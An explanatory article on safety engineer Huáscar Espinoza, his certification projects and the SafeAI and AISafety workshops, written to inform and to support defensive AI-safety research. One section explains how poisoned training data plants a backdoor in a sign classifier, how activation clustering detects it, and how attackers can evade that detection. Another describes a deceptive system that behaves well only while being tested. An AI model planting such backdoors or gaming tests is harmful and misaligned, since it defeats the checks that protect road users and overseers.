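# Huáscar Espinoza and the SafeAI and AISafety workshops

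## Who is Huáscar Espinoza, and what did he work on before and beside AI safety?

Huáscar Espinoza is a computer scientist who works on the safety of machines that depend on software. He spent much of his career at research institutes in France and Spain, where he led European projects on how to certify the electronics in cars, trains and aircraft. Since about 2022 he has worked for the Brussels-based public body through which the European Union co-funds electronics research. People in AI safety know him mainly for two workshop series he co-founded in 2019 at general AI conferences: SafeAI at AAAI and AISafety at IJCAI. The workshops matter because they brought machine-learning researchers together with engineers who already had methods for deciding whether a machine is safe enough to use.

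Those methods are where Espinoza started, and most of his own technical work consists of attempts to make them cheaper.

### How engineers approve a dangerous machine

A safety-critical system, such as a car's brakes or an airliner's flight control computer, is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Its makers have to give other people good reason to believe it is acceptably safe, work that engineers call assurance.

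It begins with hazards, meaning states of the system that can lead to harm. An electronic brake has at least two obvious ones. The car could fail to slow when the driver presses the pedal, or brake hard on a motorway when the driver hasn't. For each hazard, the engineers ask what could cause it, how bad the result would be and how likely it is. They use the answers to set requirements, which are stricter where the harm would be worse. Then they collect test results, calculations, code reviews and records of who checked what as evidence that the design meets those requirements.

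In many industries the makers also write a safety case, because test results alone don't explain why anyone should believe the brake is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The makers split the top claim ("this brake is acceptably safe on public roads") into claims about each hazard, and split those again until every branch ends in something a reader can check. The stated use and environment matter because an argument about a car on dry asphalt proves little about the same car on ice.

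Certification is the last step, a formal decision by an authority or independent body that the system meets a required standard. How independent that body must be varies by industry. Carmakers chose to do without certification in the traditional sense, according to *Open Platform for EvolutioNary Certification Of Safety-critical Systems*, a set of slides from OPENCOSS, a project that Espinoza coordinated. The car standard instead calls for an assessment by someone independent of the department that did the safety work, who may work elsewhere in the same company.

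### From timing models to robots

Espinoza earned his doctorate in computer science at the University of Evry, near Paris, according to the biography that the European robotics project RobMoSys published when he became its coordinator. In the mid-2000s he was at CEA LIST, the digital-systems institute of the French atomic energy commission, on a European Union scholarship for Latin American students. There he studied embedded systems, the computers built into other machines, and in particular whether they complete their tasks on time.

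Software designers often draw their designs in a standard graphical language called UML, which has few ways to record how long a task may take or how much memory it needs. MARTE (Modeling and Analysis of Real-Time and Embedded systems) extends UML to cover such properties, and Espinoza sat on the committee that wrote it. In *A General Structure for the Analysis Framework of the UML MARTE Profile*, Espinoza, Dubois and colleagues compared two older extensions. They found one easy to use but hard to extend with new properties, and the other flexible but too complicated for most users. Their proposal let engineers add or remove properties without rewriting the extension.

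The paper's running example is a speed regulator, which holds a car at the speed the driver has selected. One task measures the speed and another adjusts it, and both need the same stored speed value. The designer marks each task's longest possible running time and deadline on the diagram, and an analysis tool works out whether every task will meet its deadline.

For example, suppose the regulator's measuring task takes at most 3 milliseconds and must run every 10, while its adjusting task takes at most 5 and must finish within 20. Measuring has priority. In the worst case, both tasks come due at once, so adjusting waits 3 milliseconds, runs for 5 and finishes after 8, well within its limit. On a processor half as fast, the same program needs 6 milliseconds to measure and 10 to adjust. Measuring then runs three times before adjusting can finish, so adjusting finishes after 10 + 3 × 6 = 28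 milliseconds and misses its deadline.

MARTE also lets the designer note where such a number came from and how precise it is, as Thales, CEA and INRIA's *Reference MARTE Tutorial* (2007) explains. The diagram then shows whether the number is an estimate or a measurement, which an assessor would want to know. Espinoza also contributed to SysML, a related language for describing whole systems, including hardware.

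He later moved to Tecnalia, a research organisation in the Basque Country, where he led the cyber-security and safety group and coordinated OPENCOSS, which began in October 2011, and AMASS, which began in April 2016. By 2018 he was back at CEA LIST and had taken over RobMoSys from Sara Tucci. That project applied the same approach to robots, building their software from parts that come with models of what they do. He also founded Adronika, a small company that sells drone-based services. According to his profile at the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, he has chaired or served on the programme committees of more than ten regular conferences and workshops, so he already had organising experience when he turned to AI.

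### Paying for the same proof twice

OPENCOSS and AMASS both dealt with the cost of getting a product approved again after it changes. A luxury car of the early 2010s had more than 80 electronic control units running millions of lines of code, and manufacturers keep changing them. Each change can force a company to rebuild its entire safety case, the arguments and evidence behind an approval, according to the entry with the same title as the slides in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. This is partly because nobody can easily tell which claims in a collection of documents depended on the part that changed, so the cautious response is to redo everything.

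Moving a part to a different industry costs even more. Railways, carmakers and aircraft makers each developed their own standards and vocabulary, a situation OPENCOSS called a "Babel Tower". A supplier whose part is approved for cars may have done nearly all the work a railway requires but have no accepted way to show it.

The project addressed this by turning the documents into linked records. One set lists each requirement in the standards, another the claims of the safety argument, and a third the evidence. An engineer who replaces a component can follow the links from its old test results to the claims that relied on them, and review only those claims. To reuse evidence in another industry, the engineer compares the requirements of the two standards. The old evidence is enough for requirements that match fully, but the engineer has to supply what is missing for those that match in part.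 A few requirements have no counterpart. The partners also wanted a shared language for these comparisons and open-source tools to manage the records.

The speed regulator can show what this buys. Suppose a supplier has a software module that works out a car's speed from the pulses of sensors on its wheels, and now wants to sell it to a train builder, whose computer will use it to stop the train from going too fast. (The example is an illustration and not one of the project's case studies.)

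Much of the file can be reused. Code reviews, and tests showing that a given series of pulses yields the right speed, remain valid as long as the code, the compiler and its settings stay the same. The records of how the team worked are a partial match. Both industries want proof that somebody checked the design, but the car company may have used a colleague from another department, and a railway may insist on an outsider.

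Other parts of the file have to be redone from scratch. In a car with cruise control, a driver who notices that the speed is wrong can brake. In the train, the module helps guard against the driver's mistakes, so an error in it may go unnoticed until the train enters a curve too fast with hundreds of people aboard. The train therefore needs a new hazard analysis, which may call for stronger evidence than the car needed. If the train has a different processor, the timing calculation no longer applies either.

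The module also assumes that a turning wheel reflects the vehicle's movement, which the car's engineers may never have written down. When a train brakes on wet rails, its steel wheels slide and turn more slowly than the train is moving, so the module will report too low a speed just when an accurate figure matters most. The old tests were all correct, but none of them covers this. The train builder needs new tests and probably a second kind of sensor, and the railway's assessor decides on everything from the beginning.

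That last difficulty is the main argument against reuse, and a serious one. A tool that makes old evidence easy to copy also makes it easy to copy a claim into a setting where it no longer holds. The linked records can keep each claim attached to the circumstances in which somebody established it. CORDIS lists "contextual information about system components", along with arguments and evidence, among the things OPENCOSS was meant to make reusable. But somebody still has to read that information and notice relevant differences, such as slippery rails.

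### What the projects cost and what they delivered

OPENCOSS had a budget of €8.4 million for three and a half years. Its partners included the train maker Alstom, the avionics arm of Thales, Fiat's research centre, the University of York and the Italian certification company Rina, according to *OPENCOSS*, a page from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula. The partners aimed to demonstrate a potential cut of 40% in the recurring cost of certifying a component across systems, and of 30% across industries. They also aimed to reduce product safety risks by 20%. The cost targets were for potential cuts, which are easier to demonstrate than lower costs in a real certification.

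AMASS was the larger successor. Its partners proposed to extend the frameworks of OPENCOSS and of SafeCer, a parallel project on certifying systems built from reusable components (AMASS, 2015). According to CORDIS, the project ran from April 2016 to March 2019 and cost €20.3 million, of which the EU paid €6.2 million. Thirty partners from eight countries took part.

According to RobMoSys, Espinoza coordinated AMASS while he led the group at Tecnalia. *ECSEL JU Project AMASS*, from AENEAS, one of the industry associations behind the funder, names his Tecnalia colleague Alejandra Ruiz as coordinator. Espinoza left for CEA LIST before the project ended, so Ruiz most likely took over from him. Tecnalia was the coordinating organisation throughout.

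AMASS's technical advance over OPENCOSS was to tie the safety case to the design itself. Each component comes with a contract, a formal statement of what it guarantees and what it assumes. The speed module might guarantee a reading accurate to 1 kilometre per hour, assuming the wheels do not slide. When the train builder adds the module to the design, software can compare that assumption with what the rest of the train provides and report any mismatch before anyone builds anything. The software can check only the assumptions the supplier wrote down, so the method helps with the wet-rails problem but does not solve it.

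AMASS also had engineers examine safety and security together, because a fix for one can compromise the other. For example, encrypting the messages to a brake keeps intruders out, but the added delay can make the brake respond too late. Other tools automatically generated parts of the safety argument from the design model.

All of this went into an open-source platform made of three programs. OpenCert, the Eclipse project that Espinoza led, manages the standards, arguments and evidence that make up the assurance records. CHESS describes components and their contracts, and EPF Composer describes the process that a standard prescribes. The partners told the Commission in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3* that they had tried the platform in eleven industrial case studies from six fields. The Spanish company GMV led the one on space systems, which concerned software that controls an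 onboard instrument.

The partners reported that they had measured how far they had met their goals by benchmarking all eleven cases, but their public summary contains no percentages. The funder's reviewers rated the project "good progress" in each of its three years, a grade for projects that meet all or most of their objectives with only minor deviations. According to Chips JU's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report Year 2023*, AMASS produced 102 publications, more than any other project from the same call for proposals, along with one prototype and no patents. Eleven companies brought something new to the market as a result of the project. This is a good record for a research project, but it is weaker evidence that certification became cheaper. In July 2019, a few months after the funding ended, the Eclipse Foundation was still calling for users and contributors in its *AMASS* newsletter.

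### At the European funder

Part of the public money for AMASS had come through ECSEL, a joint undertaking (JU) through which the EU, member states and industry fund research together. Espinoza later worked there. Workshop proceedings list his affiliation as ECSEL JU in early 2022, KDT JU in the middle of that year and Chips JU in 2024. He had not changed employers, because the Key Digital Technologies (KDT) JU replaced ECSEL and was renamed Chips JU on 21 September 2023, when a new European law also tasked it with building up Europe's capacity to make semiconductors.

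On 3 April 2025, Espinoza had twenty minutes at an online Chips JU session to explain one of its calls to possible applicants and answer their questions (Chips JU, 2025). The call was for AI-assisted methods and tools to automate the engineering of software-defined vehicles, cars whose functions depend mostly on software that the maker can update. His title at Chips JU is less clear than his work, which fits the job of a programme officer. A Chips JU recruitment notice for such a post says that the officer helps to carry out the work plan, manages a portfolio of projects and follows each of them from planning to closure. Espinoza was still there in the autumn of 2025, when a message of 14 October about the JU's stand at a trade fair was sent to him at a Chips JU address. The message is part of a thread forwarded by Pruneri (2025) in *SEMICON Europa 2025*.

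The members of Chips JU are the EU, 31 participating states and three industry associations, according to the European Union's *Chips Joint Undertaking* page. In the research calls of early 2023, Chips JU selected 22 projects with a combined cost of €827 million. The EU was to pay up to €237 million and the states €241 million, leaving about €349 million, or 42%, to the companies and institutes doing the work. For 2026, the JU's executive director, Kinaret (2026), announced a similar amount from the EU, €200 million, for research calls that again include AI-assisted tools for cars.

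The decisions in Chips JU's *General Documents* show that its Public Authorities Board, where the public funders sit, approves the selection of proposals. Presenting a call does not give an official the power to choose the winners.

Some of the projects are close to Espinoza's older concerns. One is EdgeAI-Trust, on trustworthy AI for "edge" devices, which process data where it is produced rather than in a distant data centre. A similar project, FRACTAL, which finished in 2023, built a computing node for such devices that was meant to learn from its surroundings and improve its own performance. Its partners also produced AI software, a handbook for the system's safety qualification, and a tool that deliberately injects faults to test how the hardware responds. They ran software in diverse redundant copies, so that a single fault is less likely to corrupt every result in the same way. The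 reviewers found that most of the eight use cases met or exceeded their goals.

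## What does it mean to treat AI safety as an engineering problem?

The software in Espinoza's certification projects was mostly code that engineers had written and could read. A learned system instead derives its behaviour from examples its developers give it. The organisers of SafeAI and AISafety argued in the prefaces to their proceedings that such systems still need engineering, but of a broader kind than usual. They signed the prefaces jointly, with eight signatories in 2021 and ten in 2024, so Espinoza endorsed the argument but may not have written it.

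### From a design principle to a trade-off

The organisers of the 2020 SafeAI workshop wrote in their call for papers that safety in AI "should not be an option, but a design principle". A designer who follows this principle considers harm when choosing the system's task, data and sensors, instead of leaving it to a test at the end. Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021) explain in *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* that designers still face trade-offs that the principle alone doesn't resolve, because safety comes in levels, people hold different ethical standards, and liability varies in degree.

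Suppose a car brakes by itself when its camera detects a pedestrian. If its makers set it to brake at the slightest sign of one, it will hit fewer people, but it will also stop for shadows on the motorway, and the car behind may run into it. The detector's error rates determine which combinations of missed pedestrians and false stops are possible. Choosing among them is an ethical matter, because it shifts risk between pedestrians and people in cars, and a legal one, because somebody will be liable for the accidents that remain. An engineer who sets the braking threshold alone makes the ethical choice too, perhaps without noticing, and an ethicist who ignores the error rates may demand a combination that no detector can achieve.

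This is why the organisers say that people can judge such choices only "if we integrate technological and ethical perspectives into the engineering problem". They give no method for the weighing. Engineers can use their methods to show who bears which risk, but not to decide how much risk to a pedestrian is fair.

The organisers also wanted one field to cover both specific and general systems, because general ones "may lead to unanticipated risks". Engineers can try to list the ways a pedestrian detector might fail, but nobody can do that for a system whose users keep finding new tasks for it. The topics in the 2020 call therefore ranged from certification to corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it or switch it off), reward hacking (scoring well on a measure while defeating its purpose) and AGI.

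The organisers treated short-term and long-term risks the same way, an aim they stated but did not argue for. The best argument for it is that some problems of future systems already exist in milder forms. Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) noted this about value alignment in *AI Safety Landscape*, when they debated whether AGI belonged on their map. Engineers can try out remedies on today's versions of these problems, where mistakes do less harm. This breadth also has a drawback. In the opening slides of the 2021 workshop, *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2021) warned that with so many perspectives present, it was "probably possible to harshly criticise any paper here today".

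### The questions of 2021 and 2024

Three years later, *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the argument almost word for word. It listed eleven guiding questions, up from eight. Five were essentially the same: how to build trustworthy software architectures, where existing methods fall short, what industry has learned, how to rate systems by their risks, and how to develop new visions of the field. The others had changed or were new.

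| Subject | SafeAI, 2021 | AISafety, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | How to make AI systems more ethically aligned | Whether that requires engineers to specify a "bounded morality" |
| People and machines | What makes their interaction safe | The same, for automated decision-making |
| Capability and generality | How they affect safety | How they affect a system's level of risk |
| Explainability, transparency, accountability | No question | How they relate or contribute to safety |
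| Evaluation | How to evaluate systems by their risks | Also, how to evaluate AI safety itself |
| Generative AI | No question | How to safeguard generative AI and large language models |

ChatGPT came out between the two workshops and turned general systems from a forecast into a consumer product. The organisers could add generative AI as a last question without changing their reasoning. This suggests they were right to include general systems early, but also that their argument is too broad for events to contradict.

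### Espinoza on neural networks

Espinoza comes closest to stating his own view in a technical paper written with three colleagues at CEA LIST, *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2020). The paper starts from the fact that the neural networks in self-driving cars are brittle when their surroundings change, and that nobody can test them in every setting they may encounter. It describes two remedies. One is to restrict the car to a stated set of conditions, called its operational design domain. The other is to monitor the network while it runs and act when its output is too uncertain.

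It is hard to tell when a neural network is unsure. A network attaches a probability to each answer, but it can give a high probability to a wrong answer about an unfamiliar scene. One of the better ways to catch such errors is to train several networks from different random starting points and treat disagreement between their answers as a warning. But five networks need about five times the computation and memory of one, and a car has little time or hardware to spare. A warning that comes after the deadline is useless, and Espinoza had worked on the same constraint in his timing models.

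### How much can testing prove?

A hypothetical calculation illustrates why limits and monitors matter. A company wants to show by testing alone that its learned pedestrian detector misses less than a fraction *p* of the pedestrians it encounters.

If the true miss rate were exactly *p*, the chance of *n* independent encounters without a miss would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Once that chance falls to 5%, a record with no misses gives the company 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. To be that confident the rate is below one in a million, the company needs about three million encounters without a miss, or about 4.7 million if there is one miss.

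Even a miss rate of one in a million may not be good enough. If 100,000 cars each pass 30 pedestrians a day, that rate means three misses a day. The encounters used to measure the rate must also be independent, so a thousand video frames of the same man at the same crossing count as roughly one.

The evidence no longer applies when the environment changes. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in snow at dusk, and only one test encounter in 10,000 happens in those conditions. Three million test encounters then include about 300 in snow at dusk, with 0.3 expected misses, so there is a 74% chance that the company sees no misses in those conditions. If it then sells the car in a city where a tenth of encounters happen in snow at dusk, the overall miss rate is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit.

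The company also has to start counting again when it retrains the model, unless it has some other reason for confidence. After an ordinary software change, OPENCOSS's linked records let engineers look up which claims depended on the altered part. But retraining can alter any of a network's internal numbers, and nobody can tell from the new ones which old results still hold.

The company would set out such reasons in a safety case. Suppose it adds a radar that can stop the car by itself. If the camera misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000, and the radar misses at most one in 100 of those, both miss at most one in a million. To support the camera's figure, the company needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. It needs only 300 for the radar's, but they must involve pedestrians the camera missed, and collecting 300 of those on the road would again take about three million encounters.

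Engineers can address this by understanding why each sensor fails. Radar doesn't need light, so darkness should not make both sensors fail. Both might miss a child who steps out from behind a van, and engineers can stage that case. The safety case would also limit the car to conditions the tests covered, describe how it detects that it has left them, and require new tests after retraining. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue more generally in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is not enough when people need very high confidence, and that engineers must also understand how the critical parts work.

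Writing the argument down also lets other people challenge it. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, a paper on Chinese terms for safety and security, gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers claim to have mitigated every hazard they identified. An attacker who bypasses the signature check on software updates could change the car's object-detection threshold, and the claim would no longer hold, even though the original hazard analysis contained no error.

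### Why fixing the model is not enough

The radar and the restricted conditions make the car safer without changing the detector. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that no design choice about the model alone can make an AI system safe. He bases this on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who points out that a hazard leads to an accident only when conditions around the system are bad enough. Missing a pedestrian is harmless on a computer screen but deadly on a road, so an analysis of the model alone leaves out part of what makes something a hazard.

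The example closest to the detector is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone. US investigators identified the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and a failure to guard against the complacency that automation produces. A better detector might have saved this pedestrian, but Uber would still have been relying on a bored driver to catch whatever else the detector missed.

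Aviation regulators already work this way. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), the US authority certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and approves software only as part of a particular aircraft. Dobbe's argument also provides a reason that the workshop organisers left out. If a hazard depends on who is exposed to the system, engineers can't list the hazards without asking who might be harmed. He also cautions that AI is so flexible that it would be naive to expect these methods to carry over easily.

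A system defined this broadly includes company culture and law, so "engineering" may no longer be the right word for studying it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) raises the related objection that defining the field as a branch of safety engineering would exclude work that reduces harm from AI by other methods. This is a problem for the strict definition but not much of one for the workshops, whose organisers asked for work on policy, ethics and law from the start.

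### Can engineers certify something without a specification?

A conventional speed module has a specification that gives the right output for every series of wheel pulses. No one can write an equally exact rule for what counts as a pedestrian. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that in practice the training data serve as the specification, and the standard theory of learning no longer holds when conditions differ from those data. Mathematical verification does not yet solve this problem. According to the National Academies, the best methods work on networks orders of magnitude smaller than current vision systems, and it is not feasible to scale them up to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, the large general models on which others build products.

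Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps, from describing its environment to writing the safety case. Engineers struggle to specify how any learned part works and to verify that it works as specified. The developer of a foundation model also doesn't know where others will use it, and so can't properly describe the environment, set requirements or analyse hazards. Engineers already fail at these early steps. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute no modern aircraft accident to faulty verification, and all failures to safety requirements that did not cover the hazards. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the makers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

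The best reply is to design the system so that its safety doesn't depend on a proof about the learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI" and recommend the second. Engineers treat the model as an untrusted black box and put a guard around it, ideally a simple program they can verify. For example, a guard can brake for any solid object within stopping distance without having to recognize pedestrians. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI that helps engineers with their work. For each task, engineers decide whether to use AI, how they will judge whether to accept its output, and what they will fall back on.

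This works well when checking is easier than doing, but often it isn't. A guard for perception may itself need AI, and then the guard and the system it checks may make the same mistake. For this reason, one telecom engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wanted AI-generated code and AI-generated guardrails kept separate. Another interviewee thought assurance methods were two, three or four steps behind what companies were already deploying.

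### What about general or deceptive systems?

Guards and restricted conditions depend on someone knowing what the system is for. The top claim in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) reflects this, covering a system only "while operating within its defined scope". An AI agent that can do anything a person can do at a computer has few limits that could define its scope.

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is an essay by an AGI safety researcher who had earlier worked at a firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles. It grants that developers might make a language model 99.99% reliable at one task in one setting, but argues that such models still behave erratically in strange situations, and that more testing won't fix this without a deeper understanding of them. Deception makes the problem worse, because the 3/*p*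 rule assumes that a system behaves in tests as it does in use. A system that can recognise a test and behave well for its duration could pass three million trials without showing that it is safe in use.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede part of this. They write that for general agents, correctness is hard to specify and check, and that some of the danger comes from what the system can do when it works, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They still consider aligning opaque models intractable, and would rather restrict and monitor them from outside. They also regard AGI as remote, though the pace of AI since 2025 has made that forecast hard to rely on. Their case for outside checks doesn't depend on that forecast, but the checks get harder to build as the system becomes more capable than whatever is checking it.

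Safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general ones, are the most direct attempt to treat AI safety as an engineering problem. *Safety Cases* (2024) rates sixteen arguments that a developer might use, according to how soon the developer could make them, how much confidence they could give and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. Monitoring, reading a model's written reasoning and trying methods on testbeds rated highest, but no argument got the top rating on all three criteria. The approach has since spread. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) organises research on building safe AI around the engineer's sequence of specifying, designing and verifying, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a way to put the arguments together.

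Engineers in older industries also know how safety cases go wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which re-examines the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI, cites the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had largely assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades. In the essay *The gap between systems safety engineering and AI safety is…*, an engineer accepts that nobody can list everything that might happen, and credits the safety record of nuclear power and aerospace to institutions built on that assumption. These institutions require explicit safety cases, hold people legally accountable for critical decisions, and have someone other than the designer challenge the argument.

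## How did the workshops bring safety engineers and machine-learning researchers together?

Espinoza began with the engineers. The first Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE) met on 18 September 2018 in Västerås, Sweden, alongside SAFECOMP, a conference for people who work on the safety of computer-controlled machines. Espinoza, then at CEA LIST, organised it with Orlando Avila-García of the IT company Atos, Rob Alexander of the University of York and Andreas Theodorou of the University of Bath. *WAISE 2018*, the invitation that Faria (2018) forwarded to a system safety mailing list, lists Espinoza first among the organisers and gives him as the contact for questions.

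The steering committee included AI researchers who worry about losing control of advanced systems, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Roman Yampolskiy of Louisville. It also included Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon, an engineer known for his work on self-driving car safety.

The topics were just as mixed. They included standards and certification, along with all five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper published two years earlier by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford. The five are side effects, reward hacking, supervising tasks that people can't check one by one, safe trial and error, and distributional shift, which occurs when a system meets conditions its training data didn't cover. Engineers who knew how wet rails affect a wheel sensor already understood distributional shift, even if they didn't know the term.

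### Moving to the AI conferences

WAISE met again in Turku, Finland, in September 2019 (WAISE, 2019). But SAFECOMP is a conference for safety engineers, and machine-learning researchers had little reason to attend. Espinoza and four colleagues therefore took the subject to AAAI, one of the largest general AI conferences, where SafeAI met in Honolulu on 27 January 2019. AISafety followed at IJCAI in Macao on 11 and 12 August. Gleirscher (2018), while visiting York, also brought the organisers' call to engineers by forwarding it to the same system-safety mailing list.

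The organisers came from communities that seldom met. Espinoza organised the first SafeAI with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge; José Hernández-Orallo of Valencia, who studies how to measure what AI systems can do; Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool, who works on verifying neural networks; and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the aircraft and weapons maker Lockheed Martin. For AISafety, the organisers added Freddy Lécué of Thales and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, among others. John McDermid, a safety engineer at York, gave an invited talk in Macao and helped organise SafeAI six months later.

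Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's survival, co-organised SafeAI and sponsored AISafety. CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) gives two reasons for such meetings: they embed safety in the wider field of AI, and they give safety researchers somewhere to publish.

*Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference* (Barash, Castillo-Effen and colleagues, 2019) describes sixteen workshops, including SafeAI and another on dependable and secure machine learning. The other workshop's organisers combined machine learning with software engineering, security and game theory, so some of this exchange would have happened without Espinoza. SafeAI added discussion of long-term safety. Its first programme had a session on AGI safety immediately before one on automated driving, and an invited talk by Peter Eckersley on why an AGI should not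 have a utility function (a formula that ranks every outcome by how good it is).

### Ten minutes, a critic and a debate

People at a shared workshop can give their own talk, answer questions from friends and leave without talking to anyone from the other field. The organisers tried to prevent this with a format that they kept, with small changes, from the first SafeAI to AISafety 2024.

The organisers grouped the papers by topic, usually two to four to a session, and assigned each session a discussant. Each presenter had ten minutes. The discussant then critically reviewed all the session's papers and debated the individual papers and their shared problems with the presenters. A chair kept time and took questions from the audience. In 2021, poster presenters had two minutes each.

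The discussant was the most important role in bringing the two fields together. This person had to read every paper in the session and say publicly what was wrong with it. An engineer might ask which claim in a safety case a new detection method supports. A machine-learning researcher might ask whether a proposed assurance process would detect that a network had learned the wrong thing. The format couldn't guarantee such questions, since a discussant could share the authors' background and miss the same problems.

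A critic from another field could also be too harsh. In *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) asked participants to be critical but constructive, and told them that the community "must be voraciously interdisciplinary if it is to be useful".

### Finding a backdoor

A team from IBM Research won the best paper award at the first SafeAI for *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a neural network by tampering with its training data.

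For example, an attacker could slip 100 pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker into a collection of road-sign pictures and label them "speed limit". A network trained on the collection still recognizes ordinary stop signs, so it passes its tests. But anyone who puts a yellow sticker on a real stop sign can make a car that uses the network mistake it for a speed limit sign.

The IBM method uses the network's internal activations to look for the tampered pictures. The user first trains the network on the suspect data, then runs each training picture through it again and records the activations of the last hidden layer, the numbers from which the network computes its answer. The user groups these records by the network's answer. A standard algorithm then compresses the records in each group and splits them into two clusters by similarity.

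This works because the network uses different features to give both kinds of sign the same label. It classifies a genuine sign by the features of speed-limit signs, and a doctored one by the features of a stop sign plus a sticker. These features produce different activity inside the network, so with 900 genuine signs and 100 doctored ones, the algorithm should find a large cluster and a small one.

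The algorithm always returns two clusters, however, even when nobody has tampered with the data, so the user has to check whether the split is a sign of tampering. The user can compare the clusters' sizes, since an attacker usually controls only a small part of the data. Another check, which takes more computation, is to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the pictures left out. If it now classifies them as stop signs, somebody probably changed their labels.

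In tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the IBM team separated nearly all the poisoned examples from the clean ones. Clustering the raw digit images worked far worse, which supports the idea that the network's activations contain the useful evidence. The team also didn't need a separate set of data known to be clean, which companies that buy their data rarely have.

IBM later included the method in its open-source toolbox for defending machine-learning systems. But an attacker who controls the training as well as the data can defeat it by rewarding the network for giving doctored and genuine pictures similar activations, which makes the clusters merge. Researchers have since built such attacks. The problem was still open in 2023, when SafeAI's programme had three more papers on backdoors, including one on searching for them in a network's weights instead of its activations.

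### A safety case that keeps up

In Macao that August, McDermid and his York colleagues Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli approached the subject from the other direction. Their invited paper, *Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, starts from a weakness of the safety case. Engineers write most of it before anyone uses the system, based on what they expect to happen. An autonomous system then meets situations they did not expect, and its behaviour may also change.

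The York framework uses machine learning to analyse operational data from the system and turn it into evidence for the safety case, which its owners can then update. For example, the braking car's engineers may have assumed that false alarms are rare and unrelated to the weather. If records from the first thousand cars showed that most false alarms happen on wet roads at night, the engineers would have to revise the part of the argument that relied on that assumption.

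In both papers, researchers borrowed from the other field. IBM's machine-learning researchers took up a question that safety engineers ask of any supplier, whether a part contains a defect that ordinary tests won't reveal. York's safety engineers used machine learning as a tool for their own work. But when a learned model supplies evidence for a safety case, somebody has to show that the model itself is reliable. Data from operation also can't replace the argument for letting a system onto the road, because they arrive only after people have been exposed to it.

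The rest of the Macao programme, listed under *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* in the computer science bibliography dblp, shows how far apart the participants were. Victoria Krakovna and three colleagues from DeepMind presented a way to discourage side effects, the damage a system does because nobody told it not to. Their agent loses points when it makes situations harder to reach than if it had done nothing. For example, it loses points for breaking a vase, since no later action restores the vase. Alexander Turner and two colleagues instead penalised an agent for changing its ability to achieve goals other than its own.

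The side-effect researchers wanted a general penalty that would also cover harms missing from an engineer's list of hazards. By 2019, researchers had tried it mainly in tiny simulated worlds, where it's easy to say what counts as a change. A designer of household robots could reasonably want both the penalty and the list, because the list gives an assessor something definite to check.

### Test coverage and agents that rewrite themselves

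SafeAI 2021 covered a similar range of work in one online day. Rob Ashmore and Alec Banks of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory examined test coverage for neural networks. In ordinary software, coverage is the share of the code that the tests run. If a program has a special rule for speeds above 100 kilometres per hour and every test uses a lower speed, testers can see from the coverage figure that the rule is untested.

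Neural networks need a different measure from code coverage, because a single picture typically runs all of a network's code. Researchers have proposed counting neurons, for instance the share that at least one test switches on. But a set of tests can switch on every neuron without including any picture of a child at dusk. High neuron coverage is therefore much weaker evidence about a network than high code coverage is about a program, and an assessor who treats them alike would be misled.

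Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak wrote about imperfect agents that can modify themselves. Earlier theorists had shown that this ability is harmless in a perfectly rational agent, which would see that changing its goals makes its present goals less likely to be met. If an agent has a slightly wrong picture of the world, or goals slightly different from those people intended, the resulting misalignment does not grow over time. But if it sometimes picks an action that isn't the best, it may also pick a bad modification, and the modified agent then chooses the next one, so in their model the damage can grow exponentially.

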